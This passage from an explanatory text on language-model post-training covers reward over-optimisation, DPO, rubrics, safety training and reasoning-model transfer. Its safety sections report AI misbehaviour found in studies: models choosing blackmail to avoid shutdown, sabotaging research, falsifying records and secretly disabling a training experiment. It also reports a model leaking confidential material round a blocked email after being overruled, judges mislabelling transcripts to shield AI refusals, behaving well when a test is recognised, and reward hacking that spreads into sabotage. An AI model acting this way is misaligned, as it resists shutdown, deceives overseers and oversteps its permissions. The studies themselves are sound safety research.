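The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 1.67$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 43 samples.

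| Answers sampled, $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 182,000 | 11.11 | 3.33 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 16 samples. With 182,000 samples, the answer the proxy scores highest is no better on average than one chosen at random. A more reliable reward model would have a smaller $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ to 0.15 would double the peak gain to 1.67 and move the peak to about 182,000 samples. The researchers chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

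Reinforcement learning follows a similar law, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, but uses much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so the two methods' values of $d$ are not comparable. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. In these experiments, the drift penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

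Collecting new comparisons during training should help more, because people then judge the outputs the model has started to produce. If the constants stay the same, splitting the training into $k$ rounds with new labels would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gain from reinforcement learning. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 2$, four rounds would add about 0.8. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction from the formula.

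More comparisons also help, but with rapidly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain for a simplified model of RLHF:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.01$ and $K$ is large, the limit is 3.9 with 100,000 comparisons and 4.5 with a million. Comparisons can at most identify the best answer among those judged, and the best of a large random group improves only slowly as the group grows. The formula also implies that increasing $K$ helps only up to a point set by the amount of data.

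The test of this formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gain, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1 percent. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the results give little reason to prefer either logarithmic form. The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so a comparison gives no information about answers that nobody judged. Real reward models generalise to such answers, and the experiment used new prompts. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence for the formula than for the explanation behind it.

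### Better answers with less variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared RLHF with imitation in more detail. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, with GPT-4 as the judge. They also tested existing instruction-following models, first on varied new requests and then on harder ones with several steps that often built on each other.

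RLHF beat imitation on every test, inside and outside the training domain. It is less clear whether RLHF generalised better, because a model can perform better everywhere and still get worse by just as much when conditions change. From Reddit to news, the performance of the RLHF and imitation models dropped by about the same amount. The drops were also similar on the varied instructions, and RLHF's drop was much smaller only on the multi-step instructions.

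The imitation model, rather than the reward model, seems to have limited performance on news, because it wrote worse news summaries. The reward model's accuracy was 75.8 percent on Reddit and 71.6 percent on news, where people also agree with each other less. When Kirk and colleagues used it to choose the best of 16 summaries from the imitation model, the summaries improved in both domains, but the drop from Reddit to news was the same as for the imitation model alone.

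Some of RLHF's advantage may come from extra human data rather than the training method, because the RLHF models learned from human comparisons as well as examples. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations to test imitation on equal terms.

But RLHF also made the summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and found that the RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Strengthening the drift penalty made the summaries worse and even less varied. The researchers found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, possibly because the measures they used were designed for short texts.

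Less variety can be useful. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that is 90 percent sure the answer to a question is yes. It should always answer "probably", rather than "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth time. But a user who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones. Low variety can also hold back later training, because reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at a task teaches the model little if the attempts are nearly the same.

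*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why RLHF generalises. It represents each answer as a list of numerical features, such as length or politeness, and assumes that the answer's true reward is a weighted sum of them. Training can reveal how much a feature matters only if answers to the training prompts differ in that feature. If none of the prompts involve the law, for example, training gives no information about the value of legal accuracy. The main assumption, feature coverage, is that training covers almost all the features of any new answer, and that the uncovered part shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$ as the number of prompts $n$ grows.

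Under this assumption, the shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many prompts would about halve it. This fits the news results, since many of the same qualities probably make for a good summary of either a Reddit post or a news article. But the theory assumes the learner sees the true rewards, so it covers transfer to new prompts but not the reward model's errors. It also assumes that coverage will improve, which a developer can't count on when users ask for something new. For instance, safety training based on chats can fail when the same model starts using tools.

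### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses human comparisons but skips the separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical property of the reward with the drift penalty. The policy that maximises it gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

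The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. DPO puts the remaining part of the score into the logistic formula and trains the language model directly on people's choices. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and training has doubled the preferred answer's probability and halved the rejected one's, the implied score difference is $0.1 \times \log 4$, or about 0.14. This corresponds to a 53 percent chance that people will choose the preferred answer.

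A model trained this way can also judge new answers, using its implied reward. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared such judgments with those of separate reward models. The separate model was more accurate in 52 percent of experiments on test data like the training data, and in over 90 percent on data from other sources. When the data changed, the implied reward's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. It also did worse on a test of transfer from Reddit to news summaries.

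These differences can affect later training. Lin and colleagues gave a 2-billion-parameter DPO model two more rounds of training, in which a reward model chose the preferred answers. On an instruction-following benchmark, the model's answers beat GPT-4's 10.1 percent of the time before these rounds, rising to 13.9 percent with a separate reward model but only 11.1 percent with the one implied by DPO. One proposed reason is that recognising a good answer is easier than learning to write one. All the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be in much larger models.

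DPO does not prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that answer quality in DPO and similar methods follows the same law that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. A correction for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use RLHF, but alongside training with more reliable rewards. The eight-stage recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains a model on reasoning, coding, instruction following and several kinds of agent work before RLHF. This last stage improves open-ended answers that no program can check.

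*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts RLHF before the other reinforcement learning stages and restricts it in a similar way. Prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made training unstable or made it collapse, so the developers used only prompts from that data. They also removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts. In an early experiment, including the mathematics prompts lowered the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 2 percent. Larger reward models, such as those with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar outputs better.

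These failures are compatible with the good transfer from Reddit to news. On news, Stiennon and colleagues only used their reward model to compare finished summaries, and never trained a language model to raise its score. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers from a new domain and still misjudge the answers that optimisation produces.

Over-optimisation still occurs in newer systems. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance in mathematics, creative tasks and instruction following rose during training and then fell. The model had learned sentence patterns that raised its reward without improving its answers. Repeating RLHF with updated feedback can reduce the problem, but the paper identifies loss of variety as a further limit on improvement. The paper's system combines a standard reward model with a generative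 one, which compares two answers instead of scoring each separately.

Developers can also have a language model supply the preferences instead of people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, as successful for fine-tuning other language models. AI judgments are usually cheaper than human ones, so developers can collect more of them and update them more often. The same survey warns that reward models often learn correlations instead of the actual causes of people's judgments. Using an AI judge doesn't fix this problem, and it adds the judge's own biases.

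Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. A rubric for summarizing the landlord's letter might require the new rent and its starting date, and forbid anything that isn't in the letter. A language model checks each criterion, and the results add up to a reward. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate summaries on coverage, accuracy and coherence, but used those ratings only for evaluation. Their reward model learned from people's overall choices, so it had to infer what made one summary better, while a rubric states some of those reasons directly.

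Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better versions of RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which RLHF can reduce but not fully solve. The table lists the likely effects of AI feedback and rubrics on some of these problems. These effects are predictions based on how the methods work, and experiments on each problem could contradict them.

| Problem | Type | Likely effect of AI feedback and rubrics |
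|---|---|---|
| Tired or hurried people make mistakes | Tractable | Eased, though an AI judge can repeat one error across the whole dataset |
| High-quality feedback is expensive | Fundamental | Eased by cheaper AI judgments |
| A simple comparison carries little information | Fundamental | Eased by rubrics that score several criteria |
| People can't judge difficult work well | Fundamental | Partly eased when experts can write down what to check |
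| Convincing but wrong answers can mislead people | Fundamental | Partly eased by specific factual checks, but AI judges can also be misled |
| One reward can't represent people who disagree | Fundamental | Little change, though a rubric makes the chosen priorities visible |
| Optimisation exploits errors in the reward | Fundamental | Reduced by more and newer feedback, but still present |
| Outputs become less varied | Tractable | Little direct effect |

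Comparisons don't record how much better one option is than another, so they can lead to the wrong choice even when every judgment is honest. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values action A at 1. Action B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40 percent of the time and otherwise values it at 0. Comparisons therefore favour A 60 percent of the time, although B's average rating is 4. A rubric that gives B credit for specific merits would record the large difference, and might also help the evaluator notice those merits more often.

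People can miss errors in difficult work. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking AI-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A rubric helps when someone knows which errors to look for. Otherwise, the reward can still favour answers that only look right. In another of their examples, people watched a flat image of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it when it appeared to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked like a grasp from that angle. An AI judge given the same image and told "the hand must hold the object" could make the same mistake, but a sensor that detected contact could correct it.

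## Safety training by example and by explanation

Developers use imitation and RLHF to make language models safe as well as helpful, training them to be honest and refuse harmful requests. Until recently, nearly all of this training consisted of conversations, because that was how people used the models. Developers then connected the models to email accounts, files and command lines and let them work alone. In 2025, it became clear that good behaviour in a chat did not always carry over to this kind of work.

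### The blackmail test

The evidence came from fictional dilemmas written by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In the best-known one, a model handles email for an invented organisation, with instructions to serve American interests. It reads that an employee, Kyle, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or threaten to expose the affair. Models from across the industry sometimes chose blackmail. Researchers call this kind of test a honeypot because they give the model a tempting way to misbehave and see whether it does.

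Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why the Claude 4 models did this and how to stop it. They used three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They considered three possible causes: safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training in other skills might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text.

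They favour the explanation that safety training left a gap. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, while the honeypots require an agent to use tools on its own. Internet text also includes a lot of science fiction in which an AI turns on its makers, and a model may treat the honeypot as the opening of such a story. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", which suggests that part of its safety training may have been tied to the name. It still misbehaved fairly often when the scenario called it Claude.

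The researchers also note that misbehaviour fell during further reinforcement learning, even in a model with no special preparation. This counts against the idea that safety training had rewarded blackmail. It is weaker evidence about training in other skills, because these runs used only environments meant to make the model less harmful.

### Good actions and good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misbehaviour by training on dilemmas much like those in the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a second model, the AI had not taken the unethical option. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

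The researchers then generated new responses with a passage added to the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before a conversation. The most effective passage described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception, argues openly against rules it finds unjust and leaves the final decision to people. The researchers deleted the passage before training, so the model learned to respond this way without it. In one transcript, an AI faces an unfair performance comparison and could alter the data. It calls this falsification and decides to object to the comparison through proper channels. Training on such responses cut misbehaviour to about 3 percent.

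In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user has a reasonable goal and could achieve it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI has no tools, no goal of its own and nothing to lose.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
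| Similar dilemmas, correct actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the largest set of dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the text, although it looked much less like the test.

The two methods had similar honeypot scores, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the honeypot test did not reduce misbehaviour on the held-out audit measures. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit score.

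A similar difference appeared in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Sonnet 4.5 may also have scored well partly because it recognised the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed the model's internal signals that it was being evaluated, its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent. Training on a test can therefore leave a developer worse off, because it removes a warning sign while much of the problem remains.

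### Documents, stories and unused tools

If models misbehave because of text about AI in their training data, training them on different text might help. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with synthetic document fine-tuning. They took a base model, trained only to predict text, and trained it further on documents written by a language model. They then used a small set of ordinary chats to turn it into an assistant.

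Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Others were stories about an AI that acts in line with it. About 12,000 of the stories, or 30 million tokens, showed what the researchers call good mental health, with characters who set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Adding these 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The best large mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. These rates can't be compared directly with the 22 percent above, which is an average over three honeypots for a finished model.

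When the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers, the model recalled less of the constitution and made up more. They suggest that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents, while chats mainly teach it how to use that knowledge. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, although recalling it is not the same as following it. The models did not fully identify with the character in the documents. They answered "what does Claude think?" differently from "what do you think?", and Opus 4.5 showed the same gap.

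In a smaller experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to reinforcement learning environments in which a user makes a harmful request. The tools were never useful, and the user's message stayed the same. With these additions, honeypot scores improved slightly faster during training. The household agents that read remarks about blue walls gained from irrelevant variety in much the same way. Because the researchers added the tools and the new prompts together, the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

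### Whether the reasons are what helps

Kutasov and colleagues think their best methods work because they teach a principle, whereas examples of good behaviour teach only a response. As with the coin at the end of the corridor, the same behaviour can fit several rules. If an AI declines to sabotage a rival system, its action fits "never harm others to protect yourself", but also "leave rival systems alone" and "avoid anything that looks like a trap". A response that explains the decision fits fewer of these rules.

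Better writing could also explain the gains. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted a response with a system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response. A model trained on the first drafts misbehaved 19 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for one trained on the rewrites. The first drafts were already advice on ethical dilemmas, so the subject and format did little by themselves. But a rewrite can improve the decision, the reasons and the clarity at once, and the experiment didn't separate their effects.

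The plain examples may also have contained little new information, because they were responses the model already tended to give, with the bad ones removed. Training a model on an unfiltered sample of its own responses would hardly change it on average, because it already gives those responses about as often as they appear in the sample. Filtering adds information only by removing the bad ones. Responses written with an extra passage in the system prompt differ more from what the model would have produced, so the model can learn more from them.

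One side experiment supports this explanation. The researchers placed an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses, and this time left it in during training. Misbehaviour in the test fell further. The instruction contains no ethical reasoning, but it makes good behaviour less likely, so the model had more to learn from each good response.

Li and colleagues tested the role of reasons more directly. They used the method from their cheese experiment, model spec midtraining, which trains a model on explanatory documents before fine-tuning. A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. They wrote three versions of a spec with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added many detailed sub-rules and was as long as the second. They trained models on equal amounts of text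 about each version, followed by equal amounts of fine-tuning.

Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour in honeypots. They differed in how often a model misused its safety rules to justify something harmful. For Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 20 percent with bare rules to 12 percent with sub-rules and 2 percent with explanations. For Qwen3, it fell from 6 percent with bare rules to 2 percent with sub-rules and 0 with explanations. Since length and quantity were equal, this is the best evidence that reasons themselves help. The drop with sub-rules also shows that part of the benefit comes from spelling out more of what the developer wants.

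With the same method, safety training also transferred from chats to agents. The models were fine-tuned on short conversations, then tested as agents managing a company's email, where they discovered that they might be replaced. Before training, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 68 percent of cases and Qwen3 in 54 percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
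| Documents explaining the spec, then chats | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents without the chats did not come close to these results. The documents also mattered less as fine-tuning increased. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misbehaviour without any documents. At that point the test was too easy to show whether the documents still helped.

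### Where the improvement stops

OpenAI's experiment with training models on documents about AI behaviour gave much less encouraging results. The effects mostly faded after reasoning training. In chat tests, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI and the one trained on documents about badly behaved AI both did at least as well as a model trained on no such documents. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did best on a benchmark about concern for human well-being.

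OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents may simply have made AI safety more prominent to the model. The same could be true of Anthropic's stories. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what a story needs to contain, and comparing their stories with ones about badly behaved AI would help settle this.

The two companies' experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. OpenAI's documents described invented AI systems, whereas many of Anthropic's described the character the model was supposed to adopt. OpenAI also did no safety training after training on the documents, so the documents had no such training to reinforce. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this matters a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their runs rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers.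 It is therefore still uncertain whether the benefit of documents survives long training on unrelated skills. Anthropic has used its methods in every released model since Opus 4.5 and reports improvements, though it also changed other parts of the training.

Anthropic's own researchers still consider the problem unsolved. Lindsey (2026), who has access to the company's models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey wrote this in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. The two are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets before they found one that generalised well,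 and the first 10,000 examples illustrate the problem Lindsey describes.

In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in simulated jobs that were more like real deployments. Several models from other companies frequently falsified records to hide a founder's fraud, while most of the Claude models rarely or never did. In 11 of 20 runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled a training experiment it objected to. Claude models did not do this secretly, but some interfered openly without permission, including Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and the newer Opus 4.8 in five.

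Opus 4.5 had scored zero on the original honeypots. In one simulation, it worked inside a fictional Anthropic and found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. It raised this internally, and leadership told it to drop the subject. It later tried to email confidential material to outside auditors. When the system blocked the email, the model gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee and helped her write a post for researchers at other companies.

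Another experiment measured how strongly such motives can affect routine work. Claude models judged 18 transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an instruction to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. Each judge only had to record whether the model had followed the instruction, so the correct answer was always no.

| What the judge read about the use of its labels | Wrong labels from Claude Opus 4.8 |
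|---|---|
| Transcripts labelled "non-compliant" will discourage such behaviour | 74.4% |
| Transcripts labelled "compliant" will discourage such behaviour | 3.3% |

The transcripts were the same in both rows, so the difference comes from the stated consequences. With a stricter definition of compliance, 92.2 percent of calls returned the correct answer. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7 percent of the time.

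The judges applied a value, protecting an AI's right to refuse harmful work, in a job where it led them to falsify a record. This is almost the opposite of learning too narrow a lesson. Under Claude's constitution, the model should not influence AI training without permission, so the judges followed one principle at the expense of another. The experiment doesn't show which part of training produced the behaviour, but a developer who teaches broad principles should expect the model to apply some of them where the developer doesn't want it to.

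The researchers searched deliberately for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so these rates don't indicate how often these failures happen in ordinary use. They also chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to hold, which makes the lower error rates of other companies' models hard to interpret.

Fixes for specific, measurable faults seem to transfer better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training). The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used in the search, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight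 hours each. However, all ten faults already had public benchmarks, whereas there was no benchmark for coaching whistleblowers before a model did it.

### When narrow training spreads

Bad behaviour can spread much more easily than the good behaviour in those 10,000 transcripts. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. Nothing in the data concerned ethics or AI. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful or hostile, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, compared with none of the original model's.

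In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same flawed code, but the user had asked for insecure examples for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned, so the code was not the whole cause. The original model apparently generalized from what the code implied about the assistant, and a legitimate reason for writing the code removed that implication.

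Some invented numbers show why a bad example can reveal more about an assistant than a good one. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that an assistant is well-meaning and a 1 percent chance that it is malicious. A well-meaning assistant secretly inserts a flaw once in 1,000 tasks, and a malicious one does so in half of them. After one such flaw, the chance that the assistant is malicious is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 83\%.$$

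If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would probably supply it, so the chance that the assistant is malicious stays at 1 percent. Suppose instead that the assistant declines to blackmail someone, which a well-meaning assistant would always do and a malicious one would do half the time. The chance of malice then falls only from 1 to about 0.5 percent. A network does not literally make this calculation when its weights change, but training favours whatever makes the examples more likely, and a model that has read millions of stories already has some representation of a malicious character.

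In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found direct evidence for such a representation. They identified a pattern of internal activity, associated with morally questionable characters, that became stronger in misaligned models. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Although the misalignment had spread widely, further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

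The broad lesson can also be easier for a network to learn than the narrow one. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) could train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally only by penalising changes in its other answers. Without the penalty, the model learned to misbehave generally, a solution that fitted the data better for a given amount of change to the weights. The maze agent similarly learned to follow colour rather than shape.

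What the training context implies about an action also matters in reinforcement learning. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated tests, including by sabotaging safety research. Ordinary safety training with chats made it behave well in chats but not in agent work, the same gap that Kutasov and colleagues blame for blackmail. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the later misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still cheated as much.

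That result and the experiment with the instruction to stop at nothing may have the same explanation. A trait seems to spread when the assistant's character, rather than the prompt, accounts for the behaviour. A model that cheats with permission has little reason to become a cheat in general, because the prompt accounts for the cheating. When a model behaves well despite an instruction to be ruthless, the instruction can't explain its good behaviour. This would also explain why ethical reasoning made the honeypot examples so much more effective. An assistant might refuse to blackmail Kyle only because it expects to be caught, but such an assistant is less likely to explain at length why blackmail would be wrong.

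This account doesn't explain every result. If reading about a character were enough to pass on its traits, OpenAI's documents about badly behaved AI should have done lasting harm, but they didn't. One difference is that Betley and colleagues trained the assistant on its own misconduct, whereas the documents described others' misconduct. But Anthropic's stories also described others, and they helped. Researchers can explain many of these results afterwards but can't yet reliably predict which traits a new dataset will spread.

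## Reasoning models trained on checkable problems

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often at great length, before they answer. Developers train them using programs that check their answers, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. Much of the training uses mathematics and programming problems because these are the easiest to check, whereas the quality of advice is a matter of judgment. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the approach well known. Researchers disagree about how much of the resulting skill carries over to other subjects and whether the training creates new abilities.

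### Learning from right and wrong answers

In the simplest version, an attempt scores 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the working isn't scored. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train on these scores, and it uses the formula given earlier for the holiday-rental task. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each problem. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of several attempts at the same problem, and compares each attempt with that average.

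If a share $p$ of the attempts succeed, the formula gives each attempt one of two values:

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The table applies this to groups of eight.

| Successes out of 8 | Value of each success | Value of each failure | Total upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
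| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

With two successes, as in the rental example, the upward pushes on the two correct attempts total 3.46, as do the downward pushes on the six wrong ones. When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, the spread is 0. Programs add a tiny constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero, so every attempt gets a value of 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

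A model therefore learns little from very hard problems. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 92 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no success, compared with 10 percent for a problem it solves once in four attempts.

Every token in an attempt gets the same push, whether it belongs to a clever step or a pointless remark, but comparing attempts still helps to separate the two. In the group with two successes, for example, if both successes and one failure include a check of the answer, the check gets a net push of 2 × 1.73 − 0.58, or about +2.9. If one success and five failures include an unjustified guess, the guess gets 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so training discourages it even though it appeared in a correct solution.

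Rejection fine-tuning keeps only the successful attempts and imitates them, so it would copy the guess along with everything else. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compared rejection fine-tuning with GRPO on puzzles where a program could check every step. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then stalled, and most of the shortcuts it produced were invalid. GRPO kept improving and increasingly used valid shortcuts.

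### What carries over to other subjects

The broadest test of transfer, *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

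Results varied widely around those averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse in the subjects they were trained on, and six improved outside them. Two programming models from the Absolute Zero project gained 30 and 25 points in programming, and without them the average in-domain change would be a loss of 0.2 points. Some of the 30-point gain probably doesn't reflect better programming. Before reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model that made this gain passed 0.5 percent of the problems in one basic Python test, while the 3-billion-parameter version passed 67.3 percent. The larger model presumably wrote answers in a form the grader couldn't use, and training corrected this.

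The published models also differed in their training data, methods and starting points, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled study. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and trained three copies with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Test | Before | Trained on maths | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
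|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| Contest programming (LiveCodeBench) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| Practical programming (BigCodeBench) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| Finance (FinBench) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

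Maths training also helped with contest programming, but code training helped less with maths. Neither helped noticeably with law, and both lowered the medicine and finance scores. Overall, the maths-trained copy gained 3.13 points in maths and lost 1.81 elsewhere. Most of its loss in the knowledge subjects came from finance, and its average score on the other four knowledge tests hardly changed.

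The copy trained on knowledge questions did worse on the knowledge tests than before, even though its reward rose by 71 percent during training. Law, medicine and finance may have too little in common for training on a mix of subjects to help with any one of them.

Hu and colleagues tried to explain the transfer results by comparing the kinds of steps used to solve problems in each subject. They had one language model solve a sample of the test problems and another label each step as planning, calculating, checking and so on. The mix of steps was most similar between maths and code, and least similar between code and the knowledge subjects. This pattern fits the transfer results, although subjects that share kinds of steps may also be alike in many other ways.

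Longer training on maths widened the gap. After 100 steps, the model had gained 1.7 points in maths and lost 0.3 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5.

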